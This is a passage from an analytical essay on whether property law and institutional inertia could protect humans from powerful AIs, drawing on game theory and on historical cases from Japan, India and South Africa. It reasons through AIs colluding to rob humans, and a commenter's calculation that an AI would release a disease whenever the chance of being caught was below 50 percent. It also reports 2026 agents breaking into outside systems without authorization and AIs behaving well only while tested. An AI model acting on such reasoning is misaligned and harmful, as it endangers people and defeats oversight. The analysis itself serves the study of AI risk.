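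Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could also kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors have never been able to do. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs that saw an attack coming could wreck the machines they ran on and leave nothing to steal. He also thought small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the victors would just have to replace the ones they had killed. Filan expected valuable computers to become harder to break, and neither thought the question was settled.

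Human rulers also depend on administrators, who might refuse to carry out their policies. In the model in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013), legal limits work better if administrators expect that they could suffer for violating people's rights after the ruler loses power. The limits also depend on what administrators expect one another to do when they receive an illegal order, because an official who refuses alone may lose his job without saving anyone. Weaker AIs would have the same difficulty, since a strike would protect humans only if enough of the AIs expected the rest to join.

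### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the simplest version of his model, a ruler governs two groups and can be stopped only if both resist him.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the groups are farmers and merchants, and that each has 10 a year after paying its lawful taxes, which bring the ruler 3. He can try to take another 4 from the farmers. Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler gets nothing and loses his position.

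| Response to an attack on the farmers | Ruler | Farmers | Merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Only the farmers resist | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the merchants resist | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither group resists | 7 | 6 | 10 |

If this could happen only once, the merchants would stand aside, because they would rather have 10 than 9. The farmers would then give in, because resisting alone would leave them with 5 instead of 6.

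When the game repeats every year, it has more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior in which no party can gain by changing its own behavior alone. In one, each group defends the other. The merchants know that if they abandon the farmers once, the farmers will never help them again, and the ruler will rob both groups every year. By helping, the merchants lose 1 now but avoid losing 4 in every later year, so helping is worthwhile if their discount factor is at least 0.2. A ruler who expects both groups to resist leaves them alone and keeps his 3 a year.

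In another equilibrium, the ruler robs the farmers every year and gives the merchants 1 of the 4 he takes. He ends up with 6, the farmers with 6 and the merchants with 11. The farmers cannot stop him without the merchants' help. He does not rob the merchants too, because the farmers would join them in overthrowing him if they thought it would end their own losses. The merchants therefore expect 11 a year if they stay out of it and at most 10 if they help the farmers, so they will not help, however patient they are.

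The two equilibria have the same ruler, the same groups and the same losses from resisting, but they differ in what the merchants expect to happen if they let the ruler rob the farmers. Weingast thought differences between groups would make it hard for citizens to solve this problem without some central direction. He applied the theory to cases including pacts among elites and England's Glorious Revolution of 1688.

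Humans among powerful AIs would be in a weaker position than the farmers, even in the first equilibrium. The merchants defend the farmers because they will need the farmers' help later, but humans could not offer AIs such help if their resistance made no difference. Their protection would have to come from the AIs' relations with one another. Each AI would have to treat an attack on humans as a warning about the attacker, and expect the other AIs to abandon it if it did not help defend them.

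### Why a rule that many enforce has to be general

Weingast later worked with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield on how people without a ruler could enforce law, as they did in medieval Iceland and in California during the Gold Rush. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) imagine two buyers who regularly pay a seller in advance. No court can make him deliver what he promised, so the buyers can punish him only by not buying from him for a while.

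Let *P* be the price, *c* the seller's cost of delivering properly, and δ his discount factor. If he cheats one buyer, he saves *c*. Each buyer who boycotts him in the next period costs him a profit of *P* − *c*, which is worth δ(*P* − *c*) to him now. One boycott is too little to deter him and two are enough if

δ(*P* − *c*) < *c* < 2δ(*P* − *c*).

A seller who charges 10 for a good that costs him 6 to supply, and whose discount factor is 0.9, saves 6 by cheating one of his two buyers. A boycott by that buyer would cost him 3.6 and a boycott by both would cost him 7.2, so he will deliver properly only if he expects the buyer he did not cheat to punish him too.

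The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Each has its own view of what the seller owes it, based on circumstances that the other cannot easily judge, so they need a shared standard from a third party, such as village elders, a merchants' guild or a body of religious law. This third party only classifies conduct as wrongful or not and has no power to punish anyone.

Suppose the seller cheats the first buyer, who starts a boycott and announces which standard the seller broke. The second buyer will give up a period's trade to join only if she expects the same standard to protect her later. The first buyer therefore needs a standard that covers enough of her potential grievances to give her a reason to act even though nobody has wronged her. If it covers only his own, he will boycott alone and achieve nothing. Joining shows the seller and the first buyer that she still supports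 the standard. If she stayed out, they would conclude that it no longer held, and the seller could then cheat her too.

Hadfield and Weingast thus explain why law tends to apply generally without assuming that anyone cares about fairness. Their explanation covers only people whose help is needed to punish violators, though it would support Assadi if it covered everyone. They show the limit by adding a third buyer to a market where two boycotts are still enough to punish the seller. If the first two buyers belong to the elite and the third is a peasant, the rule can condemn the seller for cheating the elite and ignore what he does to the peasant, because the elite will enforce it just as well without the peasant's help.

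Weaker AIs whose labor still mattered would be in the position of the second buyer. The strongest AIs would have to offer them a standard that protected their property, perhaps even after they became obsolete. But the two groups could agree on a rule that protected obsolete AIs and left out humans. The weaker AIs' fear of being next helps humans only if those AIs doubt that such a rule would hold.

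### Where the strong might draw the line

Assadi recognizes that AIs might find a different focal point and considers three. The first is property rights only for a single superintelligence, which would have nobody else to reassure. He thinks this would require AI to improve itself extremely fast by rewriting its own software, and he gives that a 5 to 10 percent chance.

The second possibility he considers is a system of property rights that covers only AIs with a superhuman ability to coordinate. If they could coordinate perfectly, they would not need property rights to settle who gets what. Assadi doubts they could, even if they found ways to inspect one another. Fully rational parties can still fail to agree because they hide information or cannot bind their future selves. He also argues that parties who are better at coordinating need not rob those who are worse at it. Amazon, with its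 elaborate contracts and software, coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his property.

The example shows that a sophisticated organization can live under the same law as a simple one. But Amazon is not a stronger party in the relevant sense, because the police and courts would stop it if it sent people to seize the ice cream cart. Like the widow with the troublesome lodger, the seller relies on a stronger third party for his security.

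In Assadi's third alternative, only AIs have property rights. He thinks most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and mixed coalitions of humans and AIs are at least as likely as a single alliance of AIs. He also argues that if humans denied AIs any rights, the common grievance would make such an alliance more likely. In the AXRP interview, he guessed that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 percent if AIs received property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not.

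The strong cannot rob only one kind of owner if they cannot tell who owns what. Fernando Broner, Alberto Martin and Jaume Ventura made this point about government debt in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* (2010). Suppose a government wants to repay its own citizens but not foreigners. A foreigner holds a bond that promises 100. He will get nothing if he keeps it, but a citizen who holds it will get 100, so both gain if he sells it to her at any price in between. Citizens compete to buy the bonds and push the price up to nearly 100. By the time payment is due, citizens hold all the bonds, so the government pays in full even though it never cared about the foreigners.

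This protection works only if the bonds can change hands freely, the citizens have the money to buy them, and the government still wants to pay its own citizens. The government might also close the market, or pay only people who already held bonds on some earlier date.

Humans could get some protection of this kind by holding shares that AIs also wanted to own, since humans could sell those shares to AIs before a seizure. But selling would only delay the loss if the robbers could identify the bank accounts holding the proceeds as easily as they could identify human shares. Human ownership of a house or farm would be even harder to hide, because people have to live in the house and eat what the farm produces.

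*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives two reasons why an obvious line between owners is dangerous. Would-be robbers on one side can expect the rest of their side to join them, so they fear punishment less. If no other line is as clear, the robbery also looks like a special case, so the robbers have less reason to think they will be next. The post therefore expresses hope for a great variety of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendship across the boundaries, and warns against giving the groups separate laws. Hanson's 1994 essay gave similar advice about "uploads", human minds running on computers. He wanted them to live and work among ordinary people and trade through the same institutions, and thought it unwise to tax them specially or treat them as property.

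Laws and institutions can blur the line between humans and AIs but are unlikely to erase it, because few kinds of owner would be easier to tell apart. Economic theory allows for two outcomes, even among AIs with the same wealth and the same need for law among themselves. They would have good reason to defend every owner, including useless ones, if they doubted that robbery would stop at humans. But if each of them expected it to stop there, they could rob humans and go on honoring one another's property.

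## Keeping the rules because they are already in place

Powerful newcomers usually find courts, land registers, banks and habits already in place, and changing these takes time and money. Path dependence is the tendency of a rule to persist because people have invested in it and expect it to continue. If this tendency is strong enough, humans could keep their property among far more capable AIs because they held it first, even if every AI would have chosen a different rule at the start, such as one that left humans out.

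### How rules outlast their reasons

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, traces this width to the English engineer George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and saw no reason to change. Engineers have since mostly favored a broader gauge, and none of the original track or rolling stock is still in use. But new track and rolling stock have to fit what is already in use. A company that builds a new line also has to match its neighbors' gauge if it wants trains to run between their lines.

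The economist W. Brian Arthur gave four reasons why a technology can become harder to displace as more people use it, and the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) applied them to laws and governments in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. All four apply to a system of land titles. Setting it up is expensive, because somebody has to survey the land, settle old disputes and train officials, but registering one more sale costs little. Lawyers, lenders and buyers learn how to work with it. A title becomes more useful to its owner as more banks and buyers accept it. And people who expect titles to remain good plan accordingly, which helps keep them good. Paul David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, also stressed expectations, arguing that people with a common history can predict one another well enough to coordinate without anyone directing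 them.

Other institutions then come to depend on the rule. A mortgage is worth something only if the borrower owns the house. The bank that lent the money is solvent only if its mortgages are good, and a pension fund that holds the bank's bonds can pay its pensioners only if the bank is solvent. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) observed that organizations form to exploit whatever rules exist, so people form pirate crews if the rules reward piracy and firms if they reward production. Members then have a stake in the rules that made their organizations profitable.

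A small example, adapted from figures of Arthur's that Puffert reproduces, shows how a rule can survive even though everyone would do better under another. Suppose that 101 parties follow an old rule. Each gets 10, plus 0.1 for every other party that follows it, so each gets 20. Under a new rule, each would get 4, plus 0.3 for every other party that followed it. If all of them adopted the new rule, each would get 34, but the first to switch would be on its own and would see its income fall from 20 to 4. Once *k* others have switched, a party gets

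20 − 0.1*k* by staying, and 4 + 0.3*k* by switching.

A party gains by switching only when *k* is greater than 40. Even if all 101 parties know the new rule is better, none will switch unless more than 40 can be brought to switch at once.

Suppose the new rule is a legal system without human owners. Each AI would keep to the old rule because its partners, lenders and customers used that rule, even if it were certain that nobody would ever rob it. In Assadi's Alaska argument, by contrast, AIs leave humans alone because each fears being robbed next.

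### Who can afford to switch

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that people stay stuck in this way for long. As Puffert explains their objection, parties who can see the better outcome and talk to one another have every reason to reach it, and somebody can often profit by leading them there. In the example, a sponsor could pay each early switcher what it would lose at the moment it joined. The payments would start at 16 for the first, fall to 15.6 for the second, and reach zero at the forty-first, for a total of 328. The rest would switch without payment, and together the parties would gain 1,414 in every later period. A sponsor who could collect even a quarter of one period's gain would make a profit.

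Pierson replies that this works better for products than for institutions, because nobody can patent a constitution and borrow against its future profits, as an inventor can with a machine. Voters pay attention only occasionally, and they can seldom tell which policy caused which result. A politician who faces an election in two years suffers the drawbacks of a reform, while a successor gets the credit. People who write constitutions also make them hard to amend, sometimes to bind their rivals and sometimes to make their own promises believable. For these reasons, Pierson expects political rules to be even harder to change than technical standards.

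But most of those reasons are about human politics. AIs that planned decades ahead, understood their own institutions well and could consult one another with little effort would have fewer of these difficulties. They might find it easy to assemble the forty-one parties in the example.

A party with enough power can also force a change. Pierson notes that rule-makers can use their authority to rewrite the rules in their own favor, so that a small advantage grows into a large one. Governments can sometimes move everyone from one path to another at once, as the British government did when it introduced metric units. He warns against making too much of this, since going metric was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together. Where switching is expensive, he thinks governments will often be unable or unwilling to force it.

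But a stronger party may lose little by cancelling one group's titles and leaving everyone else's alone. Similarly, a railway company can close a branch line without changing the gauge of the whole network, and the closure hurts mainly the people who live along it. How much other people lost would depend on how many of their own loans, contracts and businesses relied on the cancelled titles. North concluded that political institutions are stable only if organizations have a stake in keeping them. A weak holder therefore needs to know who else would lose if her title became worthless.

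### AIs that grow up inside human law

Assadi expects AIs to acquire such a stake because he thinks they will enter the economy gradually. AIs already surpass nearly everyone at some tasks, but when he wrote they still failed at others that most office workers could do. He infers that AIs will not go straight from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to need it. In between, they will work with humans, and it will make sense for them to use human property law. He believes that by the time human labor is worth nothing, they will be "stuck with" rules descended from ours.

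This depends on how fast AI can improve itself. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the key number, *r*, is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. When AIs do the research, better software also means more research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress runs away, while if *r* is below 1, progress slows. Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it. He still considers a runaway unlikely, because recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which a sudden burst of self-improvement would lack.

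Even gradual progress might leave AIs only loosely tied to human law. A few years of owning property could give AIs much less to lose than centuries of dealings have given humans, though AIs that traded at machine speed might build up contracts quickly.

If the rules tend to lock in, the rules in place when AIs first own anything matter a great deal. Pierson illustrates the importance of early steps with an urn that contains one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first eight draws are red, the urn holds nine red balls and one black, so the next draw has a 90% chance of being red. Later draws change the proportions less and less.

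In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett predicts that the first AIs able to make long-term plans will be too weak to take over the world, and that some will have goals their makers did not intend. Like Salib and Goldstein, he would give such AIs legal rights, starting in this early period, so that they had less reason to escape or hide their goals, though he would also keep some controls on them. An AI with these rights would begin owning property under a legal system that already protected humans.

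A commenter objected that an AI would look for ways around the law whatever the law allowed. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it is allowed to own property, and more still if it also does things that nobody would allow, such as secretly releasing a disease. Barnett answered, much as Assadi does, that an AI of roughly human ability would get more paperclips by trading than by theft or violence, because humans could imprison it or switch it off if they caught it. He made an exception for the few AIs whose goals required them to break the rules.

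The reader then described an AI that could double its wealth by having certain people die in a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. Suppose that it would lose everything if caught. With a 60 percent chance of doubling its wealth, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average, and an AI that cared only about the average would go ahead. If the chance of being caught were 80 percent, the average would fall to 0.4 times its present wealth, and it would obey the law. Such an AI would break the law whenever the chance of being caught was below 50 percent, and an AI that kept getting more capable could expect its chance to fall below that level.

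So Barnett's argument shows why weak AIs might begin by obeying the law, and path dependence has to explain why strong ones would continue. Even if human police could not stop them, AIs could run the courts and restrain one another under laws descended from ours, if by then enough of their own affairs depended on those laws. But laws can change a great deal over generations. Assadi himself points out that property in the Roman Republic differed from property in Song China or modern America. AIs could preserve the legal system for centuries and still end human ownership through a series of small amendments, none of which upset any contract that mattered to them.

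Human law also relies on attitudes that AIs may not share. The reader who disagreed with Barnett thought that people seldom plot against one another because almost all of them badly want to fit in, and saw no reason to expect this of AIs. North argued that a government can change its written rules overnight, but the norms that make people accept those rules usually change slowly. A country that copies another's laws can get very different results because its norms and enforcement are different. AIs could likewise adopt human property law without feeling that stealing is wrong.

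Developers might try to instill that feeling in AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal orders even from the people they work for. The law would impose duties on these agents directly, whether or not it also gave them rights. Such an AI would leave a weak person's house alone even if it could take it without being caught. It would presumably also carry out a valid new law that transferred the house to someone else, so the owner would still depend on whoever made the laws.

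In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had entered outside organizations' computer systems without authorization. Developers had evidently not yet made AIs respect the law reliably, even while humans could still switch them off. These incidents do not prove that AIs cannot learn to respect the law.

### Japan's samurai

People have often kept legal claims after losing the power to defend them, and these cases give some idea of how far inertia can protect a weak holder. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, samurai families received hereditary stipends, usually measured in rice. Samurai were supposed to be warriors, but a long peace left them little fighting to do. The stipends still continued for some two and a half centuries, though the lords who paid them relied on samurai throughout as officials and as their only trained soldiers.

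The government that took over in 1868 needed the samurai less. In 1871 it abolished the lords' domains and became responsible for the stipends, which took up roughly a third of its spending. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it could raise an army from the sons of farmers. The same year it began to tax the stipends and offered to buy some of them out. Few accepted, and in 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and turned all the remaining stipends into bonds.

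The terms were hardest on the richest. Those with the largest stipends received bonds worth five years' income at 5 percent interest, so their annual interest was a quarter of their old stipend. Those with the smallest received fourteen years' income at 7 percent, which gave them 98 percent of their old stipend. But most of the small stipends had never been enough to live on, and inflation soon reduced what the interest would buy. Many families sold their bonds.

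The new government kept the promise to pay samurai stipends for only eight years. By the end, hardly anyone except the recipients gained from it. Many of the officials who abolished the stipends were samurai themselves, but they now had government salaries and could do without the stipends. Some samurai rebelled, and in 1877 the conscript army defeated the largest rebellion, in Satsuma.

The government still gave some weight to the former samurai's existing claims. It could have stopped paying them altogether, but it issued bonds instead and let the holders use them as capital for new banks. This gave some of them a reason to want the new order to succeed, and it was probably cheaper than fighting more of them. Humans who posed no threat could not count on a similar settlement.

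### India's princes

When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princely states had their own rulers. Nearly all of those within India's borders joined the new country, and over the next few years their rulers handed over their territories and powers. In return, the government let them keep their titles and private property and promised them annual tax-free payments, known as privy purses. The constitution that came into force in 1950 guaranteed the payments. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister in charge of the negotiations, described them as the price of what the princes had given up.

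The princes were vulnerable because they had delivered first, whereas the AI in Thompson's example pays the humans in advance. They had surrendered their states by 1950 and had no way to take them back if India stopped paying. Few people outside their households benefited from the payments. After several princes supported opposition parties in the 1967 election, the governing Congress party resolved to end the payments, even though they cost a small fraction of 1 percent of the central government's budget.

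The government took more than four years to remove the guarantee. In September 1970 a constitutional amendment passed the lower house of parliament but fell less than one vote short of the required two-thirds in the upper house. The president then tried to get around the constitution by withdrawing official recognition from every prince. In December the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an early election, won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, and had the guarantee removed from the constitution in December 1971, almost twenty-two years after it took effect.

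The rules for changing the constitution protected the princes against an ordinary majority and a shortcut by the president, but not against the larger majority that the government obtained about fifteen months after its first attempt failed. Most princes kept their palaces and private fortunes, though taxes and land reform later reduced many of these, much as taxes and falling rents gradually reduced the wealth of Britain's landed class.

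Other Indian owners lost protection in the same month, when parliament approved an amendment that let the state take property for an "amount" it set by law, which courts could no longer reject as too small. That fits the fear that people who break one promise will break others. But the government may have wanted to weaken property rights all along and started with the princes because they were unpopular.

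### South Africa's property clause

White South Africans have kept their property for longer. They had excluded the black majority from government and used the law to take its land. Philip Maseko (2026) recalls in *The economics of the land question* that the Natives Land Act of 1913 alone dispossessed millions. Before white South Africans lost control of the government in 1994, their negotiators obtained a guarantee for existing property, which section 25 of the 1996 constitution continued. The state may expropriate property for a public purpose or in the public interest, but the compensation must be just and equitable. Courts consider market value along with other factors, including how the owner acquired the property.

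This promise has now lasted about thirty years. In December 2021 the government tried to amend the constitution to allow expropriation without compensation. Briefly News' *Ramaphosa's Legal Team Defends Expropriation Act in Western Cape High Court* reports that the bill failed to get a two-thirds majority because two opposition parties voted against it, the Democratic Alliance (DA), which opposes such expropriation, and the Economic Freedom Fighters, who wanted to go further. The government then relied on an ordinary statute. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a new Expropriation Act to replace the one from 1975. The Citizen's *High Court showdown* (2026) explains that section 12(3) lets the state offer "nil compensation" in certain cases.

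The courts are now considering whether a statute can do this. Three judges of the Western Cape High Court heard five days of argument in August 2026, according to Dianne Hawker (2026) in *Unpacked*. The challengers include AfriForum, which campaigns for Afrikaners, and the DA, although it is now part of the governing coalition. AfriForum argued that section 25 has no category of expropriation without compensation, as George Herald's *Expropriation Act case* (2026) reports. The president's lawyer replied that the constitution already allows judges to decide, in some circumstances, that zero compensation is just and equitable. The judges had not yet ruled when Maseko wrote about the case on 27 August. If they find any part of the act unconstitutional, the Constitutional Court must confirm their decision before it takes effect.

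So far the change is modest. Maseko describes the conditions for nil compensation as narrow, and mentions unused land and land held for speculation. Courts also still restrain the authorities. Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order* reports that, in a separate case, the Supreme Court of Appeal stopped the city of Tshwane from expropriating land to escape an eviction order.

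Many more people have a stake in section 25 than had one in the privy purses or the stipends, because it also protects black homeowners, banks, mining companies and pension funds. The DA's leader, Geordin Hill-Lewis, told The Citizen that the case was about every family's home and every worker's pension as well as landowners. He is a party to the dispute and has reason to say so, but it would be hard to weaken the clause for white farmers without worrying other owners. Ending the stipends and the purses stopped payments to a known list of people, and nobody else's title depended on those payments.

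If the comparison holds, humans would be safer owning shares and land under the same laws as AIs than living on a special payment that AIs had promised them. The comparison is imperfect because white South Africans still have votes, money and skills, and they can emigrate. Governments since 1994 have wanted their taxes and investment, and so would have had a reason to respect their property even if the constitution had been easy to change. That may be a large part of why the clause has lasted, and humans with nothing left to offer would have to rely on the inertia of the rules alone.

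Keeping the existing property rules has also done little for the people whom the old laws left without titles. About 17 million South Africans live on unregistered communal land, according to a 2017 report that Maseko cites, and they cannot sell it or borrow against it. Although a majority of voters has been able to choose the government since 1994, many families that had no title under white rule still have none.

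## The case that the strong can keep the rules among themselves and exclude the weak

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs might rob humans without losing one another's trust. They compare this to a farmer who collects eggs from his hens every morning, which does not lead his neighbors to lock their doors against him. In the same way, they argue, an AI that saw another AI take a human's property would probably not think it a thief. It would be consistent for AIs to betray every human owner but never one another.

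Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone unless both gain from a trade. The AIs need not also agree that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans, who could not put up much of a fight and would have little to offer. The AIs would think so much faster that humans would seem little more than statues to them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to much prefer such a deal to a "joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates control almost everything on Earth.

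Every property right depends on a shared belief that the owner has it, though. An AI would own a mine on another continent only because other AIs agreed that it did. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that AIs could stop recognizing humans' property rights while still recognizing one another's. People easily recognize one another's property rights without granting any to hens. The eggs belong to the farmer, and a stranger who took them would be a thief. But people never had to revoke hens' property rights, as AIs would have to do with humans, who already own property.

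### A city owned by mice

In another thought experiment, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where the weaker party owns most of the property from the start. The city's founders let ordinary mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the law requires the human residents to obey. The humans must also use the mice's property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans will end up with almost all the real power. They do not claim to know when the revolution will come or what government will follow it, and they admit that such predictions are never certain. But they think it is clear that the city starts out of equilibrium and that its laws will change.

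The city could be in equilibrium in the game theorist's sense. If each human expects the others to jail anyone who robs a mouse, nobody gains by being the only one to rob a mouse. But the city looks unstable because all the humans would do better under different laws and can easily meet to discuss them. Much of Assadi's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether AIs could agree on new rules that easily.

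The example also makes the weaker party an unusually tempting target because the mice govern the city and own most of it. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said he expects AIs to end up with most property almost regardless of what humans do, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. His proposal is closer to a city that humans run for themselves and where mice own a few buildings. The humans might still take the buildings, but they would gain far less and so have less reason to run a risk.

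### How much risk a robbery is worth

Suppose a group of strong parties respects property among its own members, the insiders, and is thinking of robbing everyone else, the outsiders. The insiders must all agree on who is an outsider, or some of them will treat the robbery as an attack on one of their own. Each must also be confident that it will not become an outsider later. Weingast's merchants had this confidence in the equilibrium where the ruler robbed only the farmers.

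A simple illustration shows how confident they need to be. As in the case of the group that owned 1 percent of everything, risk-neutral insiders, who care only about their average outcome, gain only if the robbery adds less to their risk of ruin than the victims' share of all wealth. If that share is *h*, dividing it up multiplies each insider's wealth by 1/(1 − *h*). With an added risk of *q*, an insider therefore gains if

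(1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) > 1, which is the same as *q* < *h*.

The table gives the average outcome for an insider that starts with 100.

| Outsiders' share (*h*) | No chance of later ruin | 0.05% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100.10 | 100.05 | 95.10 |
| 10% | 111.11 | 111.06 | 105.56 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 999.50 | 950 |

If outsiders own 10 percent of all property, the insiders can rob them at almost a one-in-ten risk of ruin and still come out ahead on average. If outsiders own 0.1 percent, a one-in-a-thousand risk cancels the gain. If outsiders own 90 percent, as the mice might, the insiders come out ahead on average even if the robbery will probably ruin them.

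Humans own nearly everything today, but AIs cannot yet take it. By the time they can, humans may own only a small share. Humans would be in most danger if AIs became strong enough to rob them while humans still owned a lot.

An insider that disliked risk would be more cautious. Suppose an AI values each doubling of its wealth equally and would lose 99 percent of it if the line moved. It would join in robbing the owners of 10 percent of all wealth only if the chance of the line moving were below about 2.3 percent. The illustration also leaves out any damage from the robbery itself and assumes the robbers agree on how to divide what they take.

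### Where the line could run

Filan objected to Assadi that AIs could exclude everyone who no longer does useful work. Assadi had given two purposes for property. It settles who can use what, so a woman who owns a house knows where she will sleep and does not have to go door to door looking for an empty one. It also rewards work, so a man who owns a restaurant and keeps its profits has a reason to clean the floors. Filan doubted that either purpose gave AIs much reason to include humans who produced nothing.

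Insiders could fairly easily recognize a line between people who do useful work and people who don't, since they could see who earned wages. They would also have a reason not to rob anyone who does useful work, because they might lose that work.

The line between those who work and those who don't is less stable, since working AIs can expect to become obsolete too. Assadi compared it to the maxim that those who do not work shall not eat, which would also exclude anyone who retires. He wondered whether AIs might want to retire, as some startup founders do after ten years of hard work. Filan replied that a company building an AI to do work would try not to give it that wish, and Assadi did not base his argument on AIs wanting to retire.

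Insiders who wanted a more secure dividing line could protect all AIs, useful or not, and exclude only humans, so that an AI that lost its job would still be protected.

The strong might also exclude anyone who could not take part in their way of doing business. Assadi borrowed an argument from the writer Katja Grace about why people do not trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for us, and we would gladly pay them if we could explain the job. On this view, people exclude animals because animals cannot understand an offer, a problem humans would not have with AIs. Filan answered that AIs might have ways of cooperating that humans understood no better than ants understand a joint-stock company. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered every important one.

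Assadi replied that humans could keep the kinds of property they did understand if they and the AIs had started in the same legal system. He added that some AIs would also lack the newest way of cooperating and would worry about who would be excluded next. Filan accepted that this would restrain the more advanced AIs as long as more such advances in cooperation were still to come.

But the ant example explains only why we don't hire ants. A builder who wants the ground under an ants' nest would still want it if the ants could talk. They could then make him an offer, but he would have reason to accept only if it was worth more to him than the ground.

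### Rules for creatures with limits

AIs might find it easier than people do to live by a rule with many exceptions. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao (2024) gave one reason in an Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, later a chapter in a Routledge book (October 2025). He argued that people benefit from general rules because they can remember and process only so much information, are prone to bias and favoritism, and find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Chiao suggested that advanced AI might let people do without general rules too, and that the rule of law could lose value as other technologies came to serve its functions.

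A shopkeeper who respects other people's property could not keep track of a separate rule for each of a million owners, so she follows one simple rule that protects weak and strong owners alike. AIs that could remember a different rule for every owner on Earth, and rely on one another to remember it too, could exclude humans with little difficulty. But exclusion does not require a superhuman memory. For centuries, many legal systems prevented slaves, and often married women, from owning property.

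The most important of Chiao's three limits here is the difficulty of coordinating, which greater intelligence may not remove. Gans points out in *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence* that economists have in effect studied superintelligent agents for over a century, because critics have always complained that the people in their models reason too well. Based on general equilibrium theory, which studies how all the markets in an economy fit together, he expects that superintelligences would constrain one another and that coexistence is more likely than not, though it may not be happy.

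The standard models in that theory assume that each party already owns certain things and that no one can take them by force. These models can show that brilliant agents would still have reasons to trade, but not that such agents would honor the property rights of someone too weak to defend them.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with humans and other AIs, a larger role for law than Chiao expects. It also considers what would follow if AIs wrote, interpreted and administered the law. These AIs would still need law, but they could decide whom it protected.

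Human experience is a poor guide to whether strong parties that don't care about the weak would exclude them, because nearly everyone in any human society has some sympathy for others. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers sociopaths as a possible test. They are almost as safe to those around them as other people are, though they cheat more. But they live among people who care about others, and they would probably behave differently in a society of only sociopaths.

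### Minds open to inspection

People usually have to judge a stranger's honesty from his past behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting one another's minds. If that proved hard, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty. Two AIs could also oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests, or perhaps fuse into one.

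Humans could not make such deals because they would lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design of their own or to tell an AI's honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

Inspection would weaken the fear of being next, because an AI that saw another rob humans could check what the robber planned to do to it. Suppose that robbing humans would otherwise give each insider a 2 percent chance of later ruin, because some insiders would start planning to rob the rest. That risk would outweigh the gain if humans owned 0.1 percent of all wealth, but not if they owned 10 percent. If inspection exposed 99 of every 100 such plans in time, the chance of ruin would fall to 0.02 percent, and robbing humans would be profitable in both cases. With these figures, inspection has to expose more than 95 percent of the plans before the smaller robbery is profitable.

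The AIs could reduce the risk further by jointly building a successor and handing it their power. They could then no longer rob one another, and each would have to fear only that the successor might betray it.

Older AIs might have reason to oppose any rule that protected only parties that could inspect each other, because an older AI that could not understand a much newer one would be no better than a human at spotting a swindle.

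### Why AIs might still distrust one another

Assadi accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do, but he doubts that their difficulties will disappear. One difficulty is hidden information, because an AI that lets others inspect its mind to prove that it plans no theft may also reveal how strong it is and the lowest price it would accept. Two AIs could avoid this by building a neutral inspector that reads both minds and reports only whether it found a plan to steal. Assadi discusses a similar device, the "treaty bot", which two parties design together to enforce an agreement. He warns that one party could secretly build in a back door that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find.

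AIs would also have difficulty making lasting commitments, because one that passes inspection today may have changed by next year. Assadi told Filan that AIs' values would drift as developers made and copied some kinds more than others, and that no AI keeps its values in a separate file where they would stay fixed. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking, and an honest AI could not vouch for its successors.

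He also thinks that the neural networks behind today's AIs are opaque even to themselves. They resemble brains more than software whose behavior a programmer can prove in advance, so two AIs that exchanged copies of their code might learn little about each other's intentions. Filan thought AIs would still have an advantage over humans, because their makers can record how they trained them and examine every artificial neuron. Assadi saw more promise in simulation. He said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to run a copy of that person through a thousand situations to see whether the copy would commit fraud. AIs could do this to one another because they are easy to copy, although a copy that recognized the test might behave well only during the test.

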